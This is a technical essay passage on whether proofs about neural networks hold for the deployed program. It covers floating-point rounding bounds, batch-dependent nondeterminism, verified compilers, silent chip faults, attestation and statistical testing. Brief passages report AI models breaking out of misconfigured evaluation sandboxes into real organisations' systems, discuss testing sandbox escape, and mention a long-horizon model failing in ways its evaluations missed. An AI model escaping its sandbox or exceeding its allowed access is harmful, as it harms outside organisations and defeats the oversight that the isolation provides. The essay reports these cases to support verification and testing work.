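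For an ordinary network, rounding mostly threatens proofs with very small margins. If the weights come from an attacker, even a large margin in real arithmetic offers no protection, because the attacker can make the rounding errors as large as the margin without changing the proof. In both cases, the engineer needs an upper bound on the rounding error.

### How much margin rounding needs

The usual limit on rounding error starts from a single operation. If no number is too large or too small for the format, the computed result equals the exact result multiplied by 1 + *δ*, where *δ* is at most *u* in size. For a format that keeps *p* binary digits, *u* = 2⁻ᵖ.

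Now take a sum of *n* products, *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ, which is what a unit in a network calculates. The program rounds each product once when it multiplies, and at most *n* − 1 more times as it adds. Each product therefore picks up at most *n* factors between 1 − *u* and 1 + *u*, and together these differ from 1 by at most (1 + *u*)ⁿ − 1. If *nu* is less than 1, this is at most *nu*/(1 − *nu*). Hence

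|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ *nu*/(1 − *nu*) · (|*w*₁*x*₁| + … + |*w*ₙ*x*ₙ|).

The bound holds for every order of addition, because no order makes a product take part in more than *n* − 1 additions. A verifier that uses it doesn't need to know the order. It does need to know the format in which the machine adds:

| Format used for adding | Binary digits | *u* | *nu* for *n* = 4,096 | *nu*/(1 − *nu*) |
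|---|---|---|---|---|
| float64 | 53 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| float32 | 24 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.00024 | 0.00024 |
| float16 | 11 | 0.00049 | 2 | void |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 0.0039 | 16 | void |

For bfloat16 the formula gives 16/(1 − 16), which is negative and so can't serve as an error bound. The expression (1 + *u*)ⁿ − 1 still applies, but it allows an error of about 8.6 million times the sum of the absolute values. Accelerators often multiply in a short format and add in float32, which reduces the bound on the addition error to the one in the second row of the table. The proof then depends on the accelerator actually adding in float32.

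Suppose the 4,096 products have an average absolute value of 0.1. Their absolute values add up to about 410, so the float32 error is at most 410 × 0.00024, or about 0.1. If a proof shows that the exact sum exceeds its limit by 0.5, the float32 result also exceeds the limit, but a margin of 0.06 is too small to guarantee this. Because the error bound depends on the absolute values of the products, it is still 0.1 when positive and negative products cancel and leave a total near zero.

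In a network with several layers, each layer stretches the error it receives and adds some of its own. Murray therefore calculates the limit layer by layer, with the new error at most *α* times the old error, plus *β*. For float32, *α* is close to the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a distance, and *β* grows with the size of the layer's inputs. The worst cases multiply across layers, so the final limit can be far larger than any error the network actually makes.

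### Why the same prompt gives different answers

In ordinary use of language models, the order of operations varies enough to change the output. Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, set to choose the most probable token every time. In theory, all the answers should have been the same, but the model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 agreed on the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When two tokens have almost the same score, a rounding error determines which one the model chooses, and every later token depends on that choice.

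When a language model produces text, the order in which a graphics processor adds numbers hardly ever changes from run to run. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave bit-for-bit identical results. Many engineers blamed parallel computing for results that differ between runs because a graphics processor divides a sum among many cores, and the order of addition does change if it adds the partial results as the cores finish.

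The same request can get different answers because the batch size, the number of requests the server processes together, changes with how many other people are using the server. Libraries choose the fastest way to divide the work for each batch size, and a different division changes the order of addition. A given batch always produces the same output, so the server's operator can truthfully call the calculation deterministic, even though a user who doesn't know about the other requests sees answers that vary.

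One of the company's tests shows the effect. It multiplies a row of 4,096 numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as one of 2,048 rows, and the results for that row differ by up to 1,669. The individual products are as large as a million, and for a typical entry their absolute values add up to about two billion. In float32, the library's default format, the bound above allows an error of about 500,000. The observed difference is roughly 300 times smaller, which suggests how pessimistic the bound can be for an ordinary calculation.

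The remedy is to fix the order of addition for each request regardless of the batch size. Attention is the hardest part, because a long text produces one very long sum that the processor has to split into pieces. Libraries normally choose the number of pieces that keeps all cores busy. The repaired version instead fixes the size of each piece, so the same numbers are always in the same piece. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that a similar mode for SGLang, another program that serves language models, produced only one distinct output in each test, whereas the normal mode produced up to 18 in 50 trials.

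Small numerical differences can matter outside formal proofs too. In reinforcement learning, one program generates a model's answers and another calculates how to change the weights, and the two usually round differently. In an experiment at Thinking Machines, the model's reward collapsed partway through training unless the engineers corrected for this mismatch. When both programs produced bit-for-bit identical results, training went smoothly without the correction.

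Because batch sizes vary, a deployed language model does not compute a single function that a proof could be about. A proof would have to cover every order of operations the server might use on every request. A counterexample would also be hard to confirm, since it might disappear when traffic on the server changed.

### Repairs and their costs

Fixing the order of operations makes the deployed network a single function again, which an interval verifier could then follow step by step, but it also slows the network down. On a smaller Qwen3 model, Thinking Machines measured 26 seconds for 1,000 answers with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved version of attention. The company had done little to optimize speed, and matrix multiplication alone lost only about 20% of its speed. The order may also change with a new graphics processor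 or library version, so an engineer would have to repeat the analysis after each such change.

*TAO* (2025), a protocol for checking that someone else's computer ran a given network, avoids much of this overhead by accepting small numerical differences. It gives each type of operation a tolerance, calculated partly from rounding bounds like the one above and partly from measured errors. If two parties disagree, the protocol narrows the dispute to a single operation. Measured tolerances are much tighter than worst-case bounds, but they come from a limited set of inputs, so a safety proof that relied on them would have to assume that hostile inputs don't cause larger errors.

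Another approach is to verify the program's code directly, with all its rounding, instead of the theoretical network. Manino and colleagues tested eight verifiers for ordinary software on 912 pieces of C code from neural networks, with known correct answers. The networks had up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave correct verdicts for 11% of the examples, wrong ones for 3%, and none for the rest, so about one verdict in five was wrong. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Supplying the code of mathematical functions, which the tools otherwise have to guess at, made almost no difference. The tools have improved over the years, but for now this approach works only for small pieces of a network.

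Integers remove the problem of order, and Jia and Rinard suggested them as a solution. Adding integers involves no rounding, as long as the total fits. Suppose a network uses 8-bit integers, from −128 to 127, for its weights and inputs. Each product is at most 16,384 in size, so 4,096 products add up to at most about 67 million. A 32-bit integer can hold more than two billion, so the sum is exact in any order, whereas bfloat16 offered no useful guarantee for a sum of this length.

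Rounding still occurs, however, when engineers convert the trained weights to integers and when the program scales large sums back to 8 bits after each layer. The resulting network differs from the trained one and may be less accurate, so the proof has to be about the new network, including every scaling step. In *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, Mistry, Saha and Biswas do this for processors that have only integer arithmetic, which are common in small control systems. They describe each operation bit by bit as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and pass it to a general-purpose solver. This was about ten times faster than earlier bit-by-bit methods on the problems that both could solve.

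Verifiers can also use mixed-integer programming for floating-point networks. FMIPVerify (Yang and colleagues, 2024) does this by enclosing the rounded values in intervals of real numbers. This makes the method sound but limits its scale. According to Murray, Yang and colleagues evaluated it on images reduced to 7 by 7 pixels and on networks about a tenth the size of his own, the smallest of which has 216,000 parameters.

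Murray's certifier handles larger networks by adding rounding to the Lipschitz test. A larger Lipschitz constant would not do, because rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount between two inputs that are almost identical. Murray therefore keeps the constant *L* for the theoretical network and accounts for rounding separately. Let *m* be the lead of the winning class that the deployed network reports for the given image. The certifier approves the image if, for every rival class,

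*m* > *Lε* + *E*₁ + *E*₂.

The term *E*₁ covers rounding at the given image, so *m* − *E*₁ is a lower limit on the theoretical lead there. Subtracting *Lε* gives a lower limit on the theoretical lead after any permitted change. Subtracting *E*₂, which covers rounding at the changed image, gives a lower limit on the lead that the deployed network will compute. The certifier also checks that no number in the calculation can become too large for the format.

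For example, the small network whose output had to stay above −0.1 had an output of 0.4 at the centre of the region, which is 0.5 above the limit. The Lipschitz term accounts for about 0.447 of this margin, leaving about 0.053 for *E*₁ and *E*₂. With so few operations on numbers below 1, float32 errors are around one ten-millionth, far below the remaining margin, so the proof carries over to the deployed network.

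The reduction in certified examples varies across real networks. The table gives the percentage of test examples that the network classifies correctly and the certifier approves. The last column uses measurements that engineers can make before deployment by also running the network in float64, where the rounding error is negligible, and comparing the results.

| Network's task | Real arithmetic | float32, worst-case bounds | float32, with measurements |
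|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |
| Characters in 62 classes (EMNIST) | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |

The CIFAR-10 network loses more than half its certificates under worst-case bounds, while the EMNIST network in the last row, which has the same hidden layers, loses almost none. The difference arises because rounding errors grow with the size of the whole input, while *Lε* grows only with the size of the permitted change. The input is about 207 times as large as the permitted change for CIFAR-10 and about 35 times as large for EMNIST.

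Each check takes a few milliseconds on a laptop. The certifier rejected all the false certificates Murray had found earlier, and it approved none of the altered networks' images at the usual perturbation size. The extra terms did not reduce the number of images approved for float64. The certifier approved no images for float16, as expected from the void entries in the table of formats.

ERAN, an older verifier that also allows for rounding, lost much more of its real-arithmetic result to rounding than Murray's certifier did. Murray compared the two on five image networks in float32 and deliberately undercounted ERAN's rounding. ERAN kept 99.6% of its real-arithmetic result on MNIST, but between 1.3% and 70% on the other four. It adds a rounding allowance for every product in its analysis, and these allowances accumulate as the network gets wider and deeper. Murray's certifier subtracts a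 single allowance from the final lead, and it kept at least 98.3% on four networks and 76.6% on CIFAR-10.

Which repair is worth the effort depends mostly on the margin. The turn adviser has a margin of 0.5 and performs only a few operations on small numbers, so its designers can subtract a float32 error bound from the margin and leave the program unchanged. A controller on an integer-only processor needs a proof about integers whatever its margin. Nobody has a useful bound on the rounding errors of a large language model that uses short number formats, but a fixed order of operations at least makes its results repeatable.

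All these repairs rely on a description of the machine's arithmetic. *TorchLean* makes this description explicit. Lean's kernel cannot reason about the processor's own floating-point numbers, so TorchLean defines 32-bit arithmetic separately, and its developers proved in Lean that interval bounds calculated with this definition enclose the exact values. The fast version of a network still runs on the processor's arithmetic, and the developers assume that the hardware and the software that drives it follow the definition.

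## Compilers, hardware and settings: is the proved program the one that runs?

Even a proof that allows for rounding is about the program as its developers wrote it. A compiler then translates that program, libraries supply routines for the graphics processor (GPU), an operating system loads it and a chip executes it. Settings determine which inputs it receives and what it may access. A fault in any of these can make the machine compute something other than the proved function.

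| Layer | What a proof can cover | What people still trust | How a fault typically shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model code | Two programs compute the same formulas | The program used as the reference | Training looks normal, but the model is worse |
| Compiler | The machine code behaves like the source code | The descriptions of the language and the processor | Wrong results for some programs or settings |
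| GPU routines | Simple rearrangements of data | Hand-tuned routines, for instance for attention | Wrong numbers for certain input sizes |
| Operating system | One program can't alter another's memory | Start-up code, device drivers | A crash or altered data |
| Chip | The circuit design meets its specification | The manufactured chip | A wrong number and no error message |
| Configuration | Access rights match a written description | The description | The right program runs in the wrong place |

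The best evidence about these layers comes from ordinary software, because engineers have used verified programs for years and others have searched them for errors.

### The record of verified software

For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues built Csmith, a tool that looks for compiler errors by generating random C programs that each have exactly one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program. Ordinary test suites had missed these bugs. Adding 10,000 random programs to the test suite of GCC, a widely used compiler, raised the share of GCC's lines that the tests run by less than half a percentage point, so tests can run a line of code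 many times without exposing its error.

CompCert has a machine-checked proof that its output behaves like the source program, but Yang and colleagues found six cases in which it silently produced wrong code. In one of them, the compiled program treated −1 as greater than 1. All six errors were in the front end, the part that reads the source program, which the proof did not cover. Two more bugs came from CompCert's mathematical description of PowerPC processors. One PowerPC instruction has only 16 bits for a distance in memory, but the description omitted this limit, so CompCert generated a distance of 44,432, which does not fit. The next program in the chain rejected this code, so the fault was visible.

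The proof did cover the middle end, which rearranges programs to make them faster. Most of GCC's bugs were in its middle end, but about six CPU-years of testing found none in CompCert's. Csmith did not generate floating-point code, however, so these tests are no evidence about how CompCert compiles the arithmetic in a neural network.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems that keep copies of the same data on several servers. In more than eight months of searching, they found no errors in the protocols, the proved rules the servers use to coordinate. The bug reports of four unverified systems contained 12 protocol bugs from a single year, but those systems were larger and had many more users.

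They found 16 bugs elsewhere in the verified systems. Eleven were in or around the shim layer, the unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. The proof for one system, Chapar, assumed a reliable network, but the shim layer used a network service that can lose or duplicate messages, so a duplicate of an old update could overwrite a newer one. In another system, Verdi, a server crashed while helping another copy catch up after it had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The code that crashed came from the proved part, but it ran out of stack memory, which the proof did not model.

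Two of the remaining bugs were in specifications. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the third system, IronFleet, so that its servers no longer filtered out repeated requests, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this omission from the specification. The last three bugs were in the verification tools. IronFleet's build program stopped reading the verifier's report too early, so it accepted any program as verified if the prover crashed, even a program that asserted a falsehood. The prover supplied with IronFleet did crash, because it came with libraries for the wrong type of processor. Testers can catch such an error by giving the tools a false statement and checking that they reject it. Fonseca and colleagues built test programs that focus on the boundaries of the proved code and detected 13 of the 16 bugs with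 them.

The longest record belongs to seL4, an operating-system kernel, the program that controls what every other program may access. Its developers report that tests and more than 15 years of use have revealed no functional defect in the 10,000 lines of proved code since the proof was finished in 2009. This self-reported record agrees with what outsiders found in CompCert and the distributed systems. During the same period, the developers found small defects in every class of unproved code, including start-up code and assumptions about the compiler and the hardware.

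seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains to be trusted. It includes about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on Arm processors, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, and hardware that works as the formal model predicts. The developers can't easily leave a piece of C code off this list by mistake. As they explain in *Which code is verified?*, a discussion on the project's forum, the prover starts from every entry point of the kernel, and the proof fails unless each function it reaches has either a proof or an explicit assumption. The list is less certain for virtual memory, the mechanism that separates programs from one another. There the developers worked out by hand which conditions the kernel has to meet, and the prover cannot tell whether they missed one.

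These assumptions would be hard to meet on an AI server. The proof requires that no device accesses memory directly, or that any device that does causes no harm, such as overwriting the kernel. GPUs normally access memory directly, so according to seL4, the proof would carry over only if someone verified the driver too. AI servers also have many cores, but the multicore version of the kernel is unverified, and developers have found defects in it. The proof that secrets do not leak doesn't cover timing, so a program's running time might still reveal information to another program.

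*seL4*, the developers' original report on the proof, assumes that the compiler is correct. The developers later removed this assumption on some processors. They used automatic tools to prove that the kernel's machine code behaves like its C code, rather than proving, as CompCert's developers did, that a compiler translates every program correctly. Their method works with an unverified compiler, but engineers have to repeat the check whenever they recompile the kernel.

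Finally, a proof can be correct and omit a step that matters. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) broke WPA2, the protocol that protects Wi-Fi networks, although its central exchange of messages, the 4-way handshake, had a security proof and no known weakness in 14 years. In the handshake, a phone and an access point agree on an encryption key. When the phone receives the third message, it installs the key and starts numbering its packets from the beginning. It encrypts each packet by combining it with a stream of bits calculated from the key and the packet number, so it must never use the same number twice with one key. But radio messages can get lost, so the access point may send the third message again, and many devices then reinstalled the key and restarted the numbering. An attacker could force this by blocking the phone's reply.

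Suppose two packets *m*₁ and *m*₂ are combined with the same stream *k*. The attacker sees *c*₁ = *m*₁ ⊕ *k* and *c*₂ = *m*₂ ⊕ *k*, where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The stream cancels out when the attacker combines these, leaving *c*₁ ⊕ *c*₂ = *m*₁ ⊕ *m*₂, so an attacker who knows one packet can read the other. The theorem about the handshake still held, because the key stayed secret and nobody could impersonate the phone or the access point. The encryption method also had a security proof, but nobody had proved anything about the two together, and the model of the handshake did not define when a device installs the key. Connected CaMeL agents fail in a similar way when each agent keeps to its own program but the system as a whole does not.

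Newer cases follow this pattern. In November 2025, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux, a cryptographic library with machine-checked proofs, gave wrong results on some Arm processors. The bug was in unproved code that replaced an instruction those processors lacked. Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements, has a formal specification, but programmers usually write the production code by hand. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* describes recent bugs in such code and concludes that a system is only as solid as its programmers' assumptions. Antithesis has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells software testing, but Fonseca and colleagues, who had no such interest, reached a similar one.

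### Is it still the same model?

AI developers rarely run one program from training to use. They train a model with one framework, then convert the weights and serve the model with another, and each step can introduce an error. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon checks training software before a long run. It reports 61 problems across 13 combinations of three frameworks and five recent models. Of these, 32 were silent, meaning that the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text, still falls as it should even though the program is training or serving the wrong model.

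Developers often check a new training program by comparing benchmark scores. *AdNanny* (2026), which describes an advertising model based on DeepSeek-R1, compares its training program with a reference implementation in this way. The two scores on a set of 164 programming problems were 86.62% and 87.26%, a difference of one problem. Such a comparison would reveal a badly broken model, but it can't distinguish harmless rounding from a small error in rare cases.

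Plumbline's checks are stricter because most of them concern a step with exactly one correct result. Before loading the weights, the system fills every parameter with NaN ("not a number"), a special value that stands out if the loading program skips a parameter. To check the export, it trains the model for one step with the learning rate set to zero, so that the exported weights should equal the original ones bit for bit. Training steps also involve rounding, so there the system compares the gradient *g*, the list of changes that training would make to the weights, with a reference gradient *g*ᵣ from an independent program:

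*s* = ‖*g* − *g*ᵣ‖ / ‖*g*ᵣ‖.

The check fails if *s* is more than four times the larger of two noise levels. One is the difference between two identical runs, and the other is the difference between a run in a short number format and one in a longer format. This rule catches many errors, but an error smaller than the noise can pass. Wen and colleagues also note that the check cannot detect a bug in code that the framework shares with the reference.

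The largest models are trained on thousands of GPUs, each of which holds part of the model, and a training plan determines how the GPUs divide the work and combine their results. Suppose one GPU computes *w*₁*x*₁, another computes *w*₂*x*₂, and the layer needs the sum. A plan that averages the two results instead of adding them gives half the correct value, but training may still make progress. The whole model does not fit on one GPU, so it cannot be run there for comparison. Rounding noise is another reason to prefer a proof here.

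In *TrainVerify*, Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025) prove that a training plan is equivalent to the undivided model. Their tool runs both on symbols instead of numbers and checks that the resulting formulas agree, so rounding does not affect the comparison. Doing this for every number in a large model would take far too long, so the tool divides the model into stages, checks them in parallel, and replaces large matrices with small ones in a way that preserves the proof. It verified the training plans for Llama 3 (405 billion parameters) and DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion). The effort seems justified, since Lu and colleagues put the cost of training Llama 3 at about $100 million.

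TrainVerify proves that dividing a model's training across GPUs does not change the formulas being computed. It is the largest result in this field by number of parameters, but it does not prove anything about how the trained models behave. The equivalence is algebraic, so it does not cover rounding, and it applies to the plan for dividing the work, not to the GPU routines that carry it out.

Proofs about those routines are harder to obtain. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of the same model in two libraries, Transformers and vLLM. Its tool, Emerge, runs both versions on the same input and looks for intermediate results that match to within about 1%. It then proposes a general rule that would explain the match, for instance that two ways of splitting a matrix into three give the same pieces. If the rule is simple enough,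 an automatic solver proves it. But vLLM computes attention in a single routine whose inner workings the solver cannot analyse, so Emerge only tests this step on random inputs.

Emerge detected 10 of 13 known bugs and found eight new problems that developers confirmed, so it is useful for finding errors. But when it reports that two versions are equivalent, that result relies on tests as well as proofs, and a random test will probably miss a fault that occurs only at a particular batch size.

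### A compiler fault in a language-model service

Such a fault reached users in 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three errors that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September. None involved the model's weights, so a proof about the weights would have remained correct.

The first error sent some requests to the wrong servers. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for a forthcoming version with a much longer context. On 29 August a routine change in how the company distributed traffic increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The next error was a faulty setting on servers with Google's TPU chips. It occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers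 to English questions.

The compiler fault was the hardest to find. To write a word, the model calculates a probability for every possible token, and the program picks at random among the likely ones. The calculation used a 16-bit number format, but the TPU compiler converted some operations to 32 bits because they ran faster. Different parts of the program then got different results for which token was most probable, and the program sometimes left that token out of the choices. Engineers had noticed the symptom in December 2024 and added a workaround.

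In late August 2025, Anthropic's engineers corrected the mismatch in precision and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second fault. A fast routine for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The fault also depended on which operations ran before or after the routine and on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. Anthropic replaced the routine with an exact one, which was slightly slower.

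A verified compiler would have prevented only one of these two faults, the fast routine's wrong results, which were caused by a compiler bug. The compiler's default settings allowed the change in precision, so a compiler that met its specification could have made the same change. To prevent it, the specification would have to require every operation to run at the precision the programmer chose. A rounding analysis like those in the previous section needs this requirement.

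The company's tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from a single bad token, so benchmark scores hardly changed. Users' complaints were the main warning, but they were hard to interpret because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the engineers could read.

### Chips that calculate wrongly

All the software runs on a chip. After 1994, when an error in the division circuit of Intel's Pentium processor forced an expensive recall, chipmakers began to prove that their arithmetic circuits meet their specifications. Such a proof covers the design but not the individual chip, which may have a manufacturing defect or wear out. The dangerous defects cause silent data corruption, in which the chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error.

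*Cores That Don't Count*, by Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google (2021), reports a few defective processor cores of this kind per several thousand machines. Shaobu Wang and colleagues (2023) tested more than a million processors at Alibaba and found that 3.61 in 10,000 could corrupt data. If the same rate applied to the computers that run the turn adviser, a fleet of 5,000 aircraft with one processor each would contain about two defective ones. Meta's report on Llama 3 (2024) attributes six of 419 unexpected interruptions to silent data corruption, over 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. That is one detected case per roughly 400 years of GPU operation. The true rate is probably higher, because errors that went unnoticed would not have been counted as interruptions.

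A defective core may give the same wrong answer every time, so repeating the calculation on that core does not help. Aircraft systems often run a calculation on several processors and compare the results. A test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 can check the large matrix products in neural networks with less computation. To check that *C* = *AB*, a program chooses a random list *r* of zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. If *C* is wrong, the two differ with probability at least one half, so ten repetitions miss the error less than once in 1,000 times. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the ten repetitions together take about 1/140 as many multiplications as the product itself. The test is exact for integers. With floating-point numbers, the program has to tolerate small differences, so it can miss a small error.

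### Linking the running program to the proof

Even if every layer works, somebody has to show that the program on the server is the one in the proof. A simple first step is to calculate a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short number that in practice changes whenever any weight changes. If the theorem includes this hash, the hash of a retrained network will visibly differ from the one in the old proof.

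Compiling the same source code twice often gives different files because the compiler records the time, the folder names or the order in which it read the files. Reproducible builds remove these differences, so anyone can compile the published source and check that the result is identical, bit for bit, to the file on the server. A match shows that the file came from that source and that compiler, but not that the compiler is correct, because everyone who uses the same faulty compiler gets the same faulty file. GPU libraries may also choose among several routines while the program runs, so identical files can still perform different operations.

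The person checking also has to know which file the server loaded. With hardware attestation, a chip calculates a hash of the software as it starts and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. A customer can verify the signature remotely and compare the hash with the reproducible build's. Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, measured how much this slows language models and found a loss of less than 7% for most typical requests, and almost none for the largest model they tried.

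Attestation adds the manufacturer and the secrecy of its keys to the trusted base. In October 2025, researchers presented TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a processor and its memory. They extracted attestation keys from machines with current Intel protection, and an attacker with such a key can forge reports. The attack requires physical access, so attestation still protects against remote intruders, but it is weak evidence if the data centre's operator is the suspect. Attestation would also not have exposed Anthropic's routing error, because each server could have reported its software accurately while receiving requests meant for another server.

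A cryptographic proof of inference removes most of these layers from the trusted base. The operator first publishes a commitment to the weights, a number that fixes them without revealing them. With each answer, the server sends a proof that the answer came from running the committed network on the given input. The customer's computer can check the proof without knowing the weights or repeating the calculation. If a compiler, a GPU routine or a chip on the server makes an error that changes the result, the server cannot produce a valid proof. The customer still has to trust the checking program, the machine it runs on and certain conjectures in cryptography.

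These proofs are slow to produce. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun and colleagues needed up to 15 minutes on a GPU to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model, though the proof was under 200 kilobytes. *zkPyTorch* (2025) reports 2.2 seconds for a VGG-16 image classifier and 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. At that speed, proving a 1,000-token answer would take almost two days. An operator could instead prove a random sample of answers after sending them, which would expose a server that is often wrong but would not stop an individual wrong answer. A small network like the turn adviser is a better candidate, but the proof would still have to arrive before the pilot acts.

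Such systems calculate with integers, so engineers must first convert the network to integers and prove the safety property for the integer version. TAO, the protocol that tolerates small numerical differences, avoids the conversion but does not provide an exact guarantee.

Researchers have begun to apply the same cryptography to training. According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), recent systems can prove that parts of a training run followed the stated rule for updating the weights. Other checks must still confirm that the run used the claimed data and settings.

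### Settings

None of these methods helps if the proved program runs under settings that the proof did not assume. Wen and colleagues cite a study of 400 program failures on a Microsoft deep learning platform, in which 35% came from differences between the developer's environment and the platform. Many of these failures at least stop the program, but a false assumption about access may produce no symptom until something exploits it. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of real organisations during security evaluations that were supposed to be isolated but weren't because of how they were configured.

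Access settings can be part of a proof. With seL4, developers can write a description of which component may access what, and on some configurations a verified program sets up exactly those rights when the machine starts. According to the seL4 project, the security theorems also state conditions the description must meet, such as isolated components having no write access to each other. Most AI systems run on cloud platforms without such a proof, where one engineer can change a network rule while another relies on the old one. Their operators can at least test whether the sandbox is isolated by having a program inside it try to reach the outside world before each run and after every change of settings.

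## Testing the assumptions by experiment

An engineer can test an assumption of the safety argument by running a program that tries to escape from its own sandbox. Experiments can also test many other assumptions, including those about the pilot's reaction time and the rate of disasters under a quantilizer's base policy. The experimenters first have to decide what to measure, which cases to test, how much error the proof can tolerate, and what result would make them give up the assumption.

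The assumption that "the pilot obeys within five seconds" is too vague to test. A testable version defines the delay as the time from the advice to the start of the turn, and covers every encounter in service, including those at night or while another alarm is sounding. Suppose the rest of the argument holds if no more than one response in 1,000 is late. The table defines three other assumptions from earlier sections in the same way, with invented tolerances for the two rates.

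| Assumption | Quantity | Population of cases | Tolerated error | Refuting result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot obeys within five seconds | Delay before the turn | All encounters in service | 1 late response in 1,000 | 7 late responses in 3,000 |
| People following the base policy rarely cause disasters | Disasters per decision | Decisions of the kind the quantilizer will make | 1 in ten million | 2 disasters in a million decisions |
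| The accelerator adds in float32 | Difference between computed and exact sum | Every sum length and batch size in use | The float32 error bound | 1 sum outside the bound |
| CaMeL's interpreter labels all untrusted data | Untrusted values without a label | Every program the planner may write | None | 1 such value |

One bad sum refutes the assumption about float32, because that assumption allows no exceptions. Assumptions about rates need statistics.

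### How many trials a small rate needs

If each of *n* independent trials fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to *e*^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This chance is 5% when *np* is about 3, so after *n* trials without a failure, the experimenters can state with 95% confidence that *p* is at most about 3/*n*. This confidence level means that a run with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time if *p* were larger than 3/*n*, not that the system has a 95% chance of being safe.

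To support a limit of one late response in 1,000, the pilots therefore need 3,000 encounters without a late response. If one response is late, the bound rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and the test needs about 4,700 encounters. Seven or more late responses in 3,000 would be good evidence against the assumption, since a true rate of one in 1,000 produces that many only about 3% of the time. One to six would be inconclusive. Even pilots who are late only once in 10,000 encounters have a 26% chance of at least one late response in 3,000. The team has to fix the number of trials in advance, because if it keeps going until it has 3,000 encounters in a row without a late response, it will eventually succeed whatever the true rate.

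Aviation authorities ask that catastrophic failures of an aircraft system occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that no test can show this for software. By the rule above, it would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 34 years. Butler and Finelli also considered having several teams write the program separately and letting the versions vote. That helps only if the versions fail independently, and confirming their independence would take as much testing as the original problem. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) had already run 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs and found that several versions failed on the same input far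 more often than they would if their failures were independent.

A quantilizer requires more data, because its bound multiplies the base policy's rate of disasters by 1/*q*. Suppose *q* is 10⁻³ and people following the base policy have made a million decisions without a disaster. The data support a base rate of at most 3 × 10⁻⁶, so the quantilizer's risk is at most 3 × 10⁻³, or one in 333. Supporting a bound of one in a million would take three billion decisions without a disaster.

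These figures also assume that the trials are independent. If the million decisions came from 1,000 people, and each person's habits determine whether they ever cause a disaster, the record counts as only about 1,000 independent trials. The bound on the base rate is then 3 × 10⁻³, and the quantilizer's bound is 3, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The same problem arises when testers generate a million prompts from 1,000 templates.

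### When use differs from the test

The 3/*n* rule applies only to the population the trials came from. If no kind of case is more than *k* times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most *k* times the rate in the test. This follows from the same inequality that gives the quantilizer its bound. If some kind of case makes up 1% of real use and never occurs in the test, up to 1% of uses may fail, however many trials the testers ran.

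Kosoy doubts that findings about today's systems will carry over to stronger ones because of such differences. She told the interviewer Petillo that a trend may hold until the system's behaviour changes abruptly, or developers may switch to a different kind of algorithm. She wants a theory that takes experimental results as inputs and predicts results in untried conditions. But she said in the interview that deep learning has no such theory yet, so for current models her point is mainly a reason to distrust extrapolation.

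In 2026, for example, OpenAI let some employees use a model trained for very long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model failed in new ways that the evaluations before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. It took the episode as support for deploying models step by step. The episode supports that approach only where the first failures are mild enough to learn from, and Kosoy's case for theory is about failures too severe for that.

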